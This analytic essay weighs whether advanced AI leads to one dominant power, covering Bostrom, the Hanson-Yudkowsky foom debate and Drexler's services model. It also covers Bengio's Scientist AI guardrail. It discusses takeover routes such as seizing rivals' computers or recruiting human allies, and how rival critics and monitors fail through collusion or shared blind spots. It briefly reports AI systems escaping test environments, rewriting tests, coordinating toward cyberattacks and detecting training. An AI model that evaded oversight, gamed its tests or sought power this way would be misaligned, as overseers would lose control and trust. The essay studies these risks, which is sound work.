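Bostrom thought it "more likely true than not" that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. Much of his case had nothing to do with AI. Human societies have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and he expected the trend to continue. A technological breakthrough could produce a singleton sooner, because an agency with a decisive lead could use its technology to stop others catching up. Someone can therefore accept his long-run prediction and still doubt that AI will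 lead to a singleton quickly.

The book explains the shorter route with a simple relationship:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. After a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the AI supplies most of it, so each improvement increases the effort available for the next. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of his chapter on speed, he expected the effort to rise and recalcitrance probably to fall. He concluded that AI would probably take between minutes and a few years to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, a pace he calls fast or moderate.

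*Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014) summarises Bostrom's chapter on the power a leading project could gain. In his historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If progress accelerates steeply, a project that starts just behind the leader may be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence. The leader would then have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination.

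Whoever has that power might still decline to use it. People have scruples, disagree among themselves and fear losing what they have. Bostrom thought a superintelligence more likely than a human group to use it. One reader in Grace's discussion argued that the United States in the early nuclear age would probably have refused a gamble with an even chance of ruling the world and an even chance of destruction, while an AI with no aversion to risk, seeking the resources of the whole universe, might accept. The last step of the argument therefore depends partly on the leading AI's autonomy, because human scruples and fears still matter if people decide what it does.

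### What a lead is worth

A short calculation shows how much depends on speed. Suppose capability grows by a factor of g every month, and a rival follows the same path as the leader L months later. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

g^L

The table gives the result for several growth rates and leads.

| Growth in capability | 1-month lead | 3-month lead | 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold a year | 1.06 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
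| Tenfold a year | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| Tenfold a quarter | 2.2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| Tenfold a month | 10 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

How much power a six-month lead gives a company depends on how fast AI is improving. If the lead makes the company 3.2 times as capable as its nearest rival, it may win most of the market but is unlikely to defeat the rest of the world. It might defeat the rest of the world if the same lead makes it a million times as capable.

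Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimated how large the factor would have to be in a guest contribution to Grace's post. A team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, and he thought such a jump unlikely. If we treat capability and productivity as the same thing, the lead it would need is

L = log 10,000 / log g

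A project that needs a ten-thousandfold gain in capability would need a lead of four years if capability grows tenfold a year, or four months if it grows tenfold a month. By the same reasoning, a richer project spending $100 billion would need only a hundredfold gain, which takes a lead of two years at the slower rate or two months at the faster one.

A reader objected that a project doesn't have to outproduce the world if it can overpower the world's armies, or steal faster than others create. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to production than to war, so governments were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to get away with robbing everyone else. He took more seriously the possibility that AI research would suddenly become the most valuable activity in the world. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources could then find itself with 90% of them,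 without producing anything new or stealing anything.

The calculation assumes that the lead stays fixed and growth never ends. Rivals can shorten the lead by imitating the leader, hiring its staff or stealing its models. Growth can also stop. Suppose each project's capability can grow tenfold a month for six months before it reaches a limit. With a six-month lead, the leader is a million times ahead when its rival starts growing, a thousand times ahead three months later, and level with it after six. To stay ahead, the leader would have to turn its capability into a lasting advantage, such as control of its rival's computers, before the rival catches up. With a one-month lead, the leader is never more than ten times ahead.

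Growth may also come in steps. If developers need three months to train each new generation of models, a company with a three-month lead will be one generation ahead, however fast its models run. Whether that lead is decisive depends on how much each generation improves on the last.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a leading project can dominate without a sudden jump. He was answering people who expected AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, with growth spread across many projects through trade and theft. The formula partly supports him, since a long lead at a modest growth rate is worth as much as a short lead at a high one. But rivals must fail to copy the project for the whole of that lead, and during the Industrial Revolution they succeeded in copying the leaders. Kokotajlo acknowledges that although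 power became concentrated in a few nations, at least a few were always near the front and kept each other in check.

### Whether improvement stays in one place

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in a long exchange of blog posts, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for a fast, local increase in an AI's capability. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions, quotes Yudkowsky's definition of fast as "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Hanson objected mainly to the claim that the increase would be local. He thought the world economy might well begin to grow a hundred or a thousand times faster sometime in the following century, but doubted that one small team would leave everyone else behind.

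Hanson asked his readers to imagine investing in a company called UberTool. It makes tools that help it make better tools, keeps the best ones to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He thought the closest real example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and broke up. Engelbart had the key insights, but useful tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

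Yudkowsky's explanation was that the feedback in Engelbart's project was too weak. A computer mouse helps a researcher work but doesn't change the researcher's brain, whereas an AI could redesign itself. He compared this to the arrival of human intelligence. A chimpanzee's brain is a quarter the volume of a human's, but four chimpanzees can't do the work of one person.

Hanson identified three great accelerations, the rise of humans, farming and industry, and argued that each favoured its pioneers less than the one before. Humans displaced their rivals almost entirely. When farming spread, perhaps half the change came from farmers taking new land and half from their neighbours copying or interbreeding with them. The places that industrialised first gained an advantage, but they needed trading partners and others could imitate them. Hanson attributed the trend mainly to information leaking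 more easily, and expected leaks to limit an AI leader's advantage as well.

He also listed conditions that affect how dominant the winner of a technological contest becomes. A few crucial design choices, unequal resources and advantages that accumulate all increase the winner's lead, while leaks, shared standards and dependence on other firms reduce it. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added other conditions, including how quickly a competitor can use its output as an input to its next round of work. They agreed on much of the theory but disagreed about which conditions AI would meet.

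Hanson thought a single team could pull away from the rest only by finding a long series of powerful ideas about "architecture", the basic design of a system. He distinguished this from "content", the many small parts and pieces of knowledge that fill the system. Developers can share content and sell it to each other, so if content matters most, the whole industry advances together. Even twenty architectural ideas that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it only about a million times (2^20), which Hanson considered nowhere near enough. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another.

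Yudkowsky supported the possibility of a sudden acceleration with some mathematics. Suppose researchers make computers twice as fast at regular intervals, and then imagine the same researchers as programs running on those computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the second takes half as long. If y is the research they have done and e^y the speed it gives them, then

dy/dt = e^y, and so y = −ln(C − t)

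where C depends on the starting point. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes six months and the third three, and the speed becomes infinite after two years. Yudkowsky didn't expect infinity, only that the pattern would last for as long as computers could otherwise have kept improving. Hanson answered that anyone can get this result by choosing two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything that slows them down. Real economies contain many such loops, and the total usually still comes to ordinary exponential growth.

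The mathematics also doesn't establish whether the acceleration is confined to one project. If ten companies run the same loop, all ten accelerate, and the gaps between them depend on who started first and what they copy from each other.

Later events partly supported both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Yudkowsky observed in 2011 that AI projects mostly wrote their own code and borrowed little from each other. But in 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a design for neural networks, and rival companies built their language models on it. Hanson had expected this kind of sharing of standards. However, those models gained a wide range of abilities from one general method applied with more and more compute, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view of intelligence than to Hanson's view of it as an accumulation of small parts.

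Past sharing may be a poor guide to what a company would do once its AI was improving itself. Grace suggests the best choice will be obvious at the time, though we can't yet tell what it will be. The inventor of writing would probably have gained little by keeping it secret in the hope of taking over the world, because writing is far more useful when other people can read. Christiano similarly argued that small groups usually sell or lease new technologies because they are worth more when more people use them. An AI that can do research by itself may be an exception, since it is useful to its owner even if nobody else has it.

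Yudkowsky also warned against taking too much comfort from Hanson's view. He wrote that it is easier to argue that AIs won't outrun each other than that AIs as a group won't outrun people, and that the AIs might then agree among themselves to take what people own. Hanson replied that AIs would need laws and institutions to keep the peace with each other, and would be reluctant to damage that system by robbing humans. If Yudkowsky is right, people could lose control even without a single dominant project.

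### From capability to power

In his book, Bostrom lists six "superpowers", including hacking, strategic planning, social manipulation and economic production. Drexler points out that, by Bostrom's definition, an agent has a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation in that area, so only one agent can have it at any time. Drexler uses the word "supercapability" for an ability that only has to be enormous by present standards. A system that can break into any of today's computers has a supercapability, but it has a superpower only if everyone else is still using computers like today's.

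Grace argues that all the copies of one AI program could together be worth more than the rest of humanity's efforts without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because different people might control them. She considers this the usual outcome for new technologies.

Drexler describes how a world could prepare so that a superintelligent agent never gained a superpower. People would first use highly capable AI services for defence, with some systems inventing attacks and others designing protections against them. Defenders would then install these protections with a large margin of safety and monitor anyone who might be a threat. Some operating systems already come with mathematical proofs of their security. An agent that appeared later might be unable to take over anything, even if it were more intelligent than any human.

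The plan works only if defenders have these services before anyone else can use them to attack. Drexler expects this because he thinks AI will emerge from a widely distributed research industry, but he also accepts that one organisation's private tools could speed up its progress enough to put it far ahead of its competitors. The defences could also centralise control. A security system able to restrain every dangerous actor on Earth would closely resemble the machine Bostrom describes, which enforces a few rules in the background, unless several independent groups ran it.

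The leader might also succeed without being stronger than everyone else combined. A reader of Grace's post cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire in the Americas with a few hundred men. Others objected that the Spaniards had help from disease and many local allies. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war between human factions and ending up in charge. If so, how large an advantage an attacker needs depends on how divided its opponents are.

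Rivals who see the danger can also combine against the leader. If the leader is 3.2 times as capable as each of four equal rivals, the four together are stronger, provided their capabilities add up. They may not always add up, because, as in Yudkowsky's chimpanzee example, several weaker minds may be unable to solve a problem that one stronger mind can. If the leader is a million times as capable as each rival, the four together are far weaker even if their capabilities do add up.

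*AGI and World Government* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that with such a lead, the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, could become the world's government without anyone planning it. The project has to decide whom its AI will obey, and the obvious answer is its own governing board. If the AI then quickly leads to superintelligence, the board controls something no one else can resist. The board might automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed, or sabotage every other attempt to build superintelligence. Only the board could decide whether to give power back, for instance by publishing the model.

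Forethought calls this speculative and lists other possible outcomes, in which rivals catch up or progress stalls. The likelihood of this outcome depends on the intelligence explosion's speed, its scale (how far the rapid progress goes before it ends) and its concentration (how well the project can manage without outside suppliers and partners). Concentration corresponds to the dependence on other firms in Hanson's list. Only speed appears in the formula, as g. Scale determines how long growth continues at that rate, and concentration affects how easily others can cut the leader off.

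The result also depends on who leads. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely leader to become a world government, because its own state has far more force and can monitor it or take it over. So even if a company won the technical race, a government might end up with the power. A single state would be harder to stop, but other countries could threaten war or refuse to supply parts for making chips until it shared its model. A group of allied states that controlled the whole chip supply chain would be least vulnerable to such pressure.

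### The dispute over speed in 2026

When Hanson and Yudkowsky began their debate, an intelligence explosion was a remote possibility. By November 2026, forecasters were disagreeing about whether it would happen within three years. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil said their main disagreement was about a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, compute stays fixed and real-world data stays roughly fixed, but better AI systems use both so much more efficiently that research keeps accelerating until it has produced something like ten years of progress in six months.

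Erdil thought the evidence too weak for high confidence and put the chance of an intelligence explosion over the next three years at 10–20%. Patel's written summary gives Erdil's figure as about 20% for an explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%, and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

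Ten years of progress in six months is a twentyfold acceleration. If capability normally grows tenfold a year, as in the second row of the table, a one-month lead makes the leader 1.2 times as capable as its rival. During the explosion, the same lead makes it about 46 times as capable, and a three-month lead makes it 100,000 times as capable. Because Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about speed, they also disagree about whether a lead of a few months could matter for more than commercial reasons.

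A software-only explosion would make concentration more likely, because a company could go through the whole process inside its own data centres. If the explosion needed new chips and factories, the leader would depend on suppliers who could also sell to its rivals. Erdil's doubts about a software-only explosion therefore count against both the speed and the concentration that Bostrom's argument requires.

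Neither forecast gives the probability that one project will dominate, because an explosion could happen in several companies at nearly the same time, or a government could intervene. On Erdil's figures, the chance that one project dominates by this route before 2029 should be well under 20%. Kokotajlo's figures allow a much higher chance, but he predicts that misaligned AIs, rather than a company, will end up in charge unless AI companies slow down substantially.

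Erdil's views have moved towards Kokotajlo's. In April 2025, Patel published an interview with Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu that included a chapter titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation is far sooner, though full automation and AGI may not mean quite the same thing. Patel, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), expects superintelligence by 2030. Others remain unconvinced. In a guest article published by the economics writer Noah Smith, Ramez Naam argues that no intelligence explosion is imminent. Smith himself, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), doubts that discussions of AI safety should centre on one.

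Christiano now also takes a rapid explosion seriously. In another of Patel's interviews, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year. This is consistent with his earlier doubts that a single small team could outcompete the world, because several developers might reach that level at about the same time. He also warned that China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of the explosion unless the laboratories secure their models and research secrets. In the formula, such a theft would cut L to almost nothing, and the leader would lose its chance to dominate. It would also lose its freedom to slow down, even if it could see its own models going wrong, because a rival would be running the same ones.

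## The case that capability needs neither an autonomous nor a unified system

Drexler's AI services proposal divides the work of advanced AI among many systems, none of which has to run the whole. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would keep one very capable system but train it to have no goals. Both designs differ from the single system that learns, makes plans and carries them out, which is often assumed in arguments for autonomy and for a single winner. If either design can match an autonomous agent, high capability does not technically require autonomy, and developers who build autonomous agents do so for other reasons.

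### General ability as a supply of services

Intelligence can mean the ability to learn, as when we call a child intelligent, or the ability to do things, as when we call an adult intelligent. Drexler (2026), in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, observes that these abilities go together in people but are separate in AI. Developers train a model, freeze it and then run thousands of copies that work without learning anything more.

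Drexler's 2019 report bases its account of general intelligence on this separation. Suppose a hospital needs to translate between Finnish and Somali. It could use an agent that learns both languages and then translates. Or it could ask a development service, which collects texts, then trains, tests and delivers a translator that can do nothing else. The services as a whole are general, because they can produce a new service for whatever task comes up next. Drexler calls the end point "comprehensive AI services", a collection that covers nearly every task, including developing further services. Some of the products will be agents, but the process that makes them doesn't have to be an agent.

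AI research consists of tasks too, so services can speed it up. One system might generate training data, another suggest designs for networks and a third run the tests, while engineers build the best results into the next generation of tools. This is recursive improvement, but no system modifies itself. Programmers do something similar when they use a compiler, a program that turns code into machine instructions, to build a better compiler. Developers already use language models to produce training data for other language models.

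The model describes how AI systems are organised, but not who owns them. One company could own every service in the research loop, and would then gain as much from a lead as the owner of a self-improving machine would. So Drexler's argument counts much more against a single dominant mind than against concentrated development.

### Designing a spacecraft

Drexler proposes that the many narrow systems in the services model could manage a large project through what he calls an agency architecture, which he bases on the way people already organise such projects. Space agencies have sent spacecraft to the Moon even though no one at an agency understands a whole spacecraft and no single mind controls the work.

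To plan a probe to one of Saturn's moons, for example, several AI systems might receive the same brief and return rival proposals, such as a light probe that takes nine years to arrive and a heavier, nuclear-powered one that takes six. Other systems, rewarded only for finding faults, would examine the proposals. AI advisers would then explain the trade-offs, and people would choose between the proposals, deciding, for instance, whether arriving three years earlier is worth the risk of launching radioactive material.

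Specialised systems carry out the chosen plan in bounded jobs. The one that designs the heat shield gets a specification, a deadline, a computing budget, and access to a materials database and a simulator. Its job ends when it delivers the design. Monitoring systems compare the results with the plan, and if the shield is eight kilograms too heavy, the planners propose changes and people choose again.

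Each system in this arrangement may have a lot of autonomy within its job, but its scope of action is small. People keep the right to make decisions about the whole project. Drexler argues that the arrangement works at any level of ability, because a more intelligent planner, critic or monitor simply does its job better. He used a small version of it to write the 2026 essay. Claude summarised the core of his twenty-seven earlier articles, and he steered the revisions and edited the result.

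### Why bounded jobs might be safe

Many AI safety researchers expect almost any ambitious goal to give an AI system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both help with nearly everything. They call this instrumental convergence. Drexler accepts the reasoning for systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals, but denies that a bounded job creates the same incentives. Suppose the heat-shield designer has ten hours and £500 of computing, and loses marks for every pound it spends. Seizing another company's computers would use up time and money, and staying on after the ten hours would earn it nothing. It also has no reason to resist a change of plan, because the project already includes steps for revising its plans.

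This is a good argument against long-term power-seeking, but it doesn't rule out cheating within the job. OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote the tests it was supposed to pass, both while doing bounded tasks. If a job is difficult enough, a system might also benefit from seizing extra computers before the deadline. The heat-shield designer is safe only if something other than its own score, such as a sandbox, enforces its limits.

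Drexler's second safeguard is rivalry between the systems. A bad plan would get through only if the planner, its critics and the monitors cooperated to hide the flaw, even though each is rewarded for exposing the others. To prevent collusion, he requires that the systems differ in knowledge and ability, that they compete, and that the critics keep no memory of earlier rounds in which they could have reached an understanding with the planner. The structure can then be trusted without requiring any single component to be reliable.

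The arithmetic shows how much depends on the systems being different. If each critic has an even chance of noticing a dangerous flaw, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that n critics all miss it is

0.5^n

If five critics each have a 50% chance of missing a flaw, and their errors are independent, all five will miss it about 3% of the time. But if the five are copies of one model with the same blind spot, the chance that they all miss it is still 50%. They can fail together this way without any agreement or shared goal. A developer who saves money by running one model in every role therefore loses most of the protection that several critics would provide.

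Collusion is also a practical concern. In September 2026, Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents in recent incidents had coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. Anyone who relies on giving AI systems rival roles now has to show that the systems remain rivals when they interact.

Even without collusion, many limited parts can behave like one agent. A company's departments have separate budgets and jobs, and its auditors check its accountants, yet the company can pursue profit for a century. Drexler correctly argued in 2019 that a system of competing services need not pursue any single goal, but a given system still might. If one objective, such as the owner's revenue, determines which plans are chosen and which services survive, the whole system may pursue it steadily although no part does. Drexler allowed for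 tendencies of this kind, which he called tropisms, after the way a plant grows towards light. He also wrote that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour needed further study.

### What language models changed

The 2019 report appeared a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early language model. Drexler expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and thought that broad ability was best built by combining them. One of his arguments against general agents was their complexity, since a single system that could do everything would have to contain all the structure of the separate services, hidden where engineers couldn't inspect it.

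With language models, developers instead trained one model on a huge range of text and found that it could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. By 2023 Drexler had conceded that this "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument from complexity. He also accepted that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them even though services had made them less valuable.

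He also did not find language models reassuring on safety. They had learned to imitate many kinds of people, so the right prompt could make one play a character with a modest task or one planning to conquer the world. The incentives in the heat-shield example don't apply to a system playing the second kind of character.

Drexler kept the distinction between a general model and a general agent. A translation system works better if it knows about medicine, law and cooking, but its only task is still to translate, so one broad model can fill many narrow roles. Drexler also thought language models had weakened the case that AI must learn by acting, since they learned a lot about the world from text alone. That was a fair reply in 2023, but developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Branwen's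 argument has therefore regained some of its force.

In the 2026 synthesis, Drexler mainly argues that autonomous drives depend on design. Like Boudry and Friederich, he contrasts evolution with selection by developers, who choose models for how well they do tasks. A model can reason about self-preservation, or pursue a goal for the length of a task, without being organised around either. Drexler lists deceptive models and models that game their rewards among the real risks, but treats them as engineering and governance problems that capability doesn't make inevitable.

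He also sees recent practice as support, because developers increasingly combine several models and tools in structured workflows. These workflows show that AI systems can have many parts, but many of them are also agents that run for hours without approval. They therefore don't show how much autonomy the parts, or the whole, will have.

### One agent or a team

Splitting work among several AI systems could be safe but still lose out commercially if teams did worse than single agents. In experiments with 2025 models, teams did worse on some tasks but not on others.

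Anthropic described one success in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). A lead agent, Claude Opus 4, divided a research question into parts and gave them to agents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which searched at the same time and reported back. On Anthropic's internal test, the system beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. It did best on questions with many separate parts, such as finding the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500.

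The team also used far more computation. Anthropic estimated that, compared with a chat, a single agent typically processes about four times as much text and a team about fifteen times as much, or nearly four times as much as the single agent. On a separate test of web browsing, the amount of text processed explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from using more computation rather than from dividing up the work.

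Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) controlled for this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* by giving single agents and teams comparable budgets. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents working independently, agents under a coordinator, agents discussing the work as equals, and a mixture of the last two. They ran 180 combinations of team, model and task, using models from three developers and tasks in finance, web browsing, planning and office work.

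On the financial tasks, where agents could analyse different figures at once, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On the planning tasks, where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Teams of independent agents also multiplied errors about seventeenfold, compared with about fourfold for teams with a coordinator.

The planning result is a problem for Drexler, because large projects involve a lot of this kind of work. If the heat shield gains eight kilograms, the fuel, the engine and the launch date may all have to change. The value of a coordinator supports his view that structure matters, but unless people do the coordinating, one system could see and direct everything. Teams also tended to help less, or to do harm, once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks, so better models may weaken the case for dividing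 the work.

The teams divided the work to do it better. Their experiments didn't measure safety or test whether rival critics would catch a planner that was hiding something. A space agency might accept a somewhat slower design process in return for such a check, as it already does with human engineers.

### A predictor without goals

Drexler and Bengio agree that drives depend on design, but Bengio thinks the usual way of designing AI already produces them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that models first learn to imitate human writing, and with it human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward the models for answers that people approve of, which teaches them to influence people. The result can be "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that nobody specified and that may not show in the system's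 answers. On this view, dividing the work among such models leaves the problem in each of them.

LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is developing his alternative, Scientist AI. LawZero breaks agency into three parts: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (roughly what this report calls scope of action). It aims to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

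The central component, the Predictor, receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it assigns a probability of 0.05 to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. A language model calculates the probability of the next piece of text, so it estimates what someone would write about the rain, which may not match how likely rain is.

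To teach the difference, LawZero plans to sort the training data into two kinds, a step it calls contextualisation. Direct measurements, proofs and the results of running code count as facts. Nearly everything else is recorded as a claim that a particular person made at a particular time, and the Predictor has to work out whether the claim is true. If a thousand people write that it rained on Tuesday, the simplest explanation is that it did, but if they write that a diet cures cancer, the best explanation may be that someone is selling it. The Predictor should learn to explain both sets of claims without repeating either. Bengio and colleagues set out what contextualisation must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it.

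The ideal answer to a question comes from Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating beliefs on evidence:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here y is the statement, x is the context, D_n is the training data, and P_0 is the set of probabilities held before seeing the data. Nobody can calculate this probability exactly for every statement, so training moves the Predictor's estimates towards it. A second component, the Explainer, helps with hard questions by suggesting intermediate statements. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might outline a proof. The Predictor estimates how likely each step is, and the system combines these estimates into an answer that people can inspect.

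Consequence-invariance is meant to keep out goals by forbidding developers from rewarding or selecting a Predictor for what happens after it gives its answers. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer playing for Brazil who wants to predict the World Cup correctly. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly. A Predictor rewarded for accuracy in the real world could likewise learn to make its predictions come true whenever they affected events. Scientist AI therefore learns only from a fixed set of data. LawZero can add the results of earlier predictions to a later set, but only as further facts to explain.

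### Using the Predictor to restrain agents

Ordinary code surrounds the Predictor and decides what to do with its answers. Before releasing one, the code asks the Predictor how likely some listed harm would be if it released the answer (p₁) and if it didn't (p₀). It then calculates

increase in risk = log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set threshold. In LawZero's example, a user describes a procedure and asks whether it would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, but also finds a 30% chance that telling the user would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, so the system would return "noprediction".

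The same test can be applied to actions proposed by another AI system, which is the first use that LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) suggests. A company would keep its existing agents, and Scientist AI would check their actions beforehand and block any that were too risky. Like the reviewer agent in Codex, it would approve actions that a person might otherwise have approved. People would still choose which harms it checks for and the threshold for blocking an action.

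Two difficulties arise even if every estimate is honest. First, doing nothing has to be safe. It is safe when the system is asked a question about toxins, but not when it is driving a car on a motorway or balancing an electricity grid. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis and a cautious default action. Second, small risks add up. A hundred answers that each raised the odds of harm by 5% would together raise them about 130-fold if the effects compounded. A threshold applied to each answer separately would let all of them through, so the designers also need a limit on the total risk.

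Capability may be the greater problem. Bengio's rule excludes training by reward for real-world results, which is how many agents acquire their skills. The Predictor has to understand an agent's plans well enough to recognise a dangerous one, without the training that taught the agent to make them. It could learn a lot from records of what agents have done, but if it were much less capable than the agents it was checking, it would fail when people needed it most. LawZero claims that its design has no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because the honesty that makes the system useful also makes deception unlikely. Even if that is true, it doesn't establish that a Predictor will be as capable as an agent trained with the same amount of compute.

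### Whether a predictor could still learn to plan

Predicting what a chess master will do requires some ability to work out good moves. Similarly, a system that predicts companies, armies and other AI systems will have to model their plans, and might come to make plans of its own. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a system must model plans, but their Predictor is meant to forecast scheming, and even the effects of its own answers, without choosing its answers because of those effects.

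Their main argument that it won't is statistical. Serious harm would usually require many wrong answers that all fitted one plan. Among the possible Predictors at a given level of accuracy, most make scattered mistakes, and very few make exactly the mistakes that a harmful plan needs. Training gives no reward for finding those few. The authors express this as a bound:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

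R is the largest fraction of Predictors that are dangerous before training, across all levels of accuracy, and C is the most that training can multiply that fraction by. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance that a trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

Their illustration is a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms a hundred users, with the Predictor checking its messages. Suppose this requires a hundred dangerous messages to each user, and that the Predictor has a 1% chance of wrongly passing any one of them. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of passing all ten thousand would be

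0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

which is zero for practical purposes. The authors say that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that the numbers are only illustrative. But independence is doing nearly all the work in the example, as it did with Drexler's five critics. If one false belief about psychology caused every mistake, the chance would be 1%. Bengio and colleagues could reply that an honest error of this sort isn't a hidden goal, and their safety claim excludes honest errors that aren't coordinated. The users would be harmed all the same. And a hidden goal would itself be a single cause of many matching mistakes, so the real question is how often training produces one.

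The theorem doesn't settle that question, because it assumes that C is limited. The paper gives reasons to expect C and R to be small, but acknowledges that neither can be calculated directly in practice. It suggests training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

A toy example in the paper shows that consequence-invariance rules out many hidden targets but not all of them. A number moves one step left or right at a time, and the Predictor's forecast affects the direction. If the world looks the same in a mirror, a fully consequence-invariant Predictor must treat left and right alike. It can't steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to steer it towards −5 in the same way. It could still steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection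 therefore depends on how much symmetry the real world has.

A hidden planner might also keep its reasoning out of the Explainer's statements. The paper argues that training would penalise this, because false explanations would conflict with the rest of the Predictor's probabilities. It concedes that some beliefs might never appear in words, and that it offers only a partial solution to the problem of getting a system to report everything it knows.

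### What LawZero had built by late 2026

The evidence for Scientist AI is still mostly mathematical, and Bengio and colleagues leave its experimental validation to future work. The experiment on LawZero's research page tests ordinary language models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters, not Scientist AI. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence, either by blanking out part of the activity or by adding random noise, and then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. With examples, they also learned to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart. Developers sometimes blank out activity during training, so a model might be able to detect that it is being trained, which is a reason to worry about existing models.

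*The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026. Its immediate aim was to build a guardrail to attach to other companies' models, and it had not decided on an eventual product. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing power from the chip company NVIDIA to train and evaluate the core components at scale. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to LawZero. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Until then, nobody can compare a Scientist AI with the agents it is supposed to restrain.

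### Adding the missing part

Both designs leave out a loop that chooses actions and carries them out, but other people can add one. With Scientist AI, a short program could list a thousand possible actions, use the Predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve some goal, carry out the best and repeat. This would be Karnofsky's agent, with an honest Predictor doing the calculation. The guardrail might block requests that serve a harmful goal, but someone with their own copy of the Predictor could run it without the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees don't prevent anyone from using the Predictor as part of an agent, and LawZero is itself working on agentic extensions.

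AI services have the same weakness. Drexler recognised in 2019 that they could make dangerous agents easier to develop. An agent may need little assembly, since OpenClaw's users only have to connect it to a language model. The defences that Drexler wants in place beforehand might limit what a rogue agent could do, but they wouldn't stop people from building one.

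## The case that institutions and values decide

Nothing in Scientist AI or in Drexler's services prevents someone from adding a loop that acts. Whether people add one depends on what they want, what the law allows and what their rivals are doing. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner considered how much room a technology leaves for such decisions, and separated technologies that require a particular form of authority from those that are merely compatible with one. The atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command, in a democracy as much as in a dictatorship, because a single bomb can destroy a city. Solar power is compatible with decentralised control but does not require it, since panels can go on a household's roof or in a utility's solar farm in the desert.

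Winner also distinguished authority inside a technical system from authority over the society around it. A ship in a storm may need a captain whom everyone obeys, but the port it sailed from does not need to be run that way.

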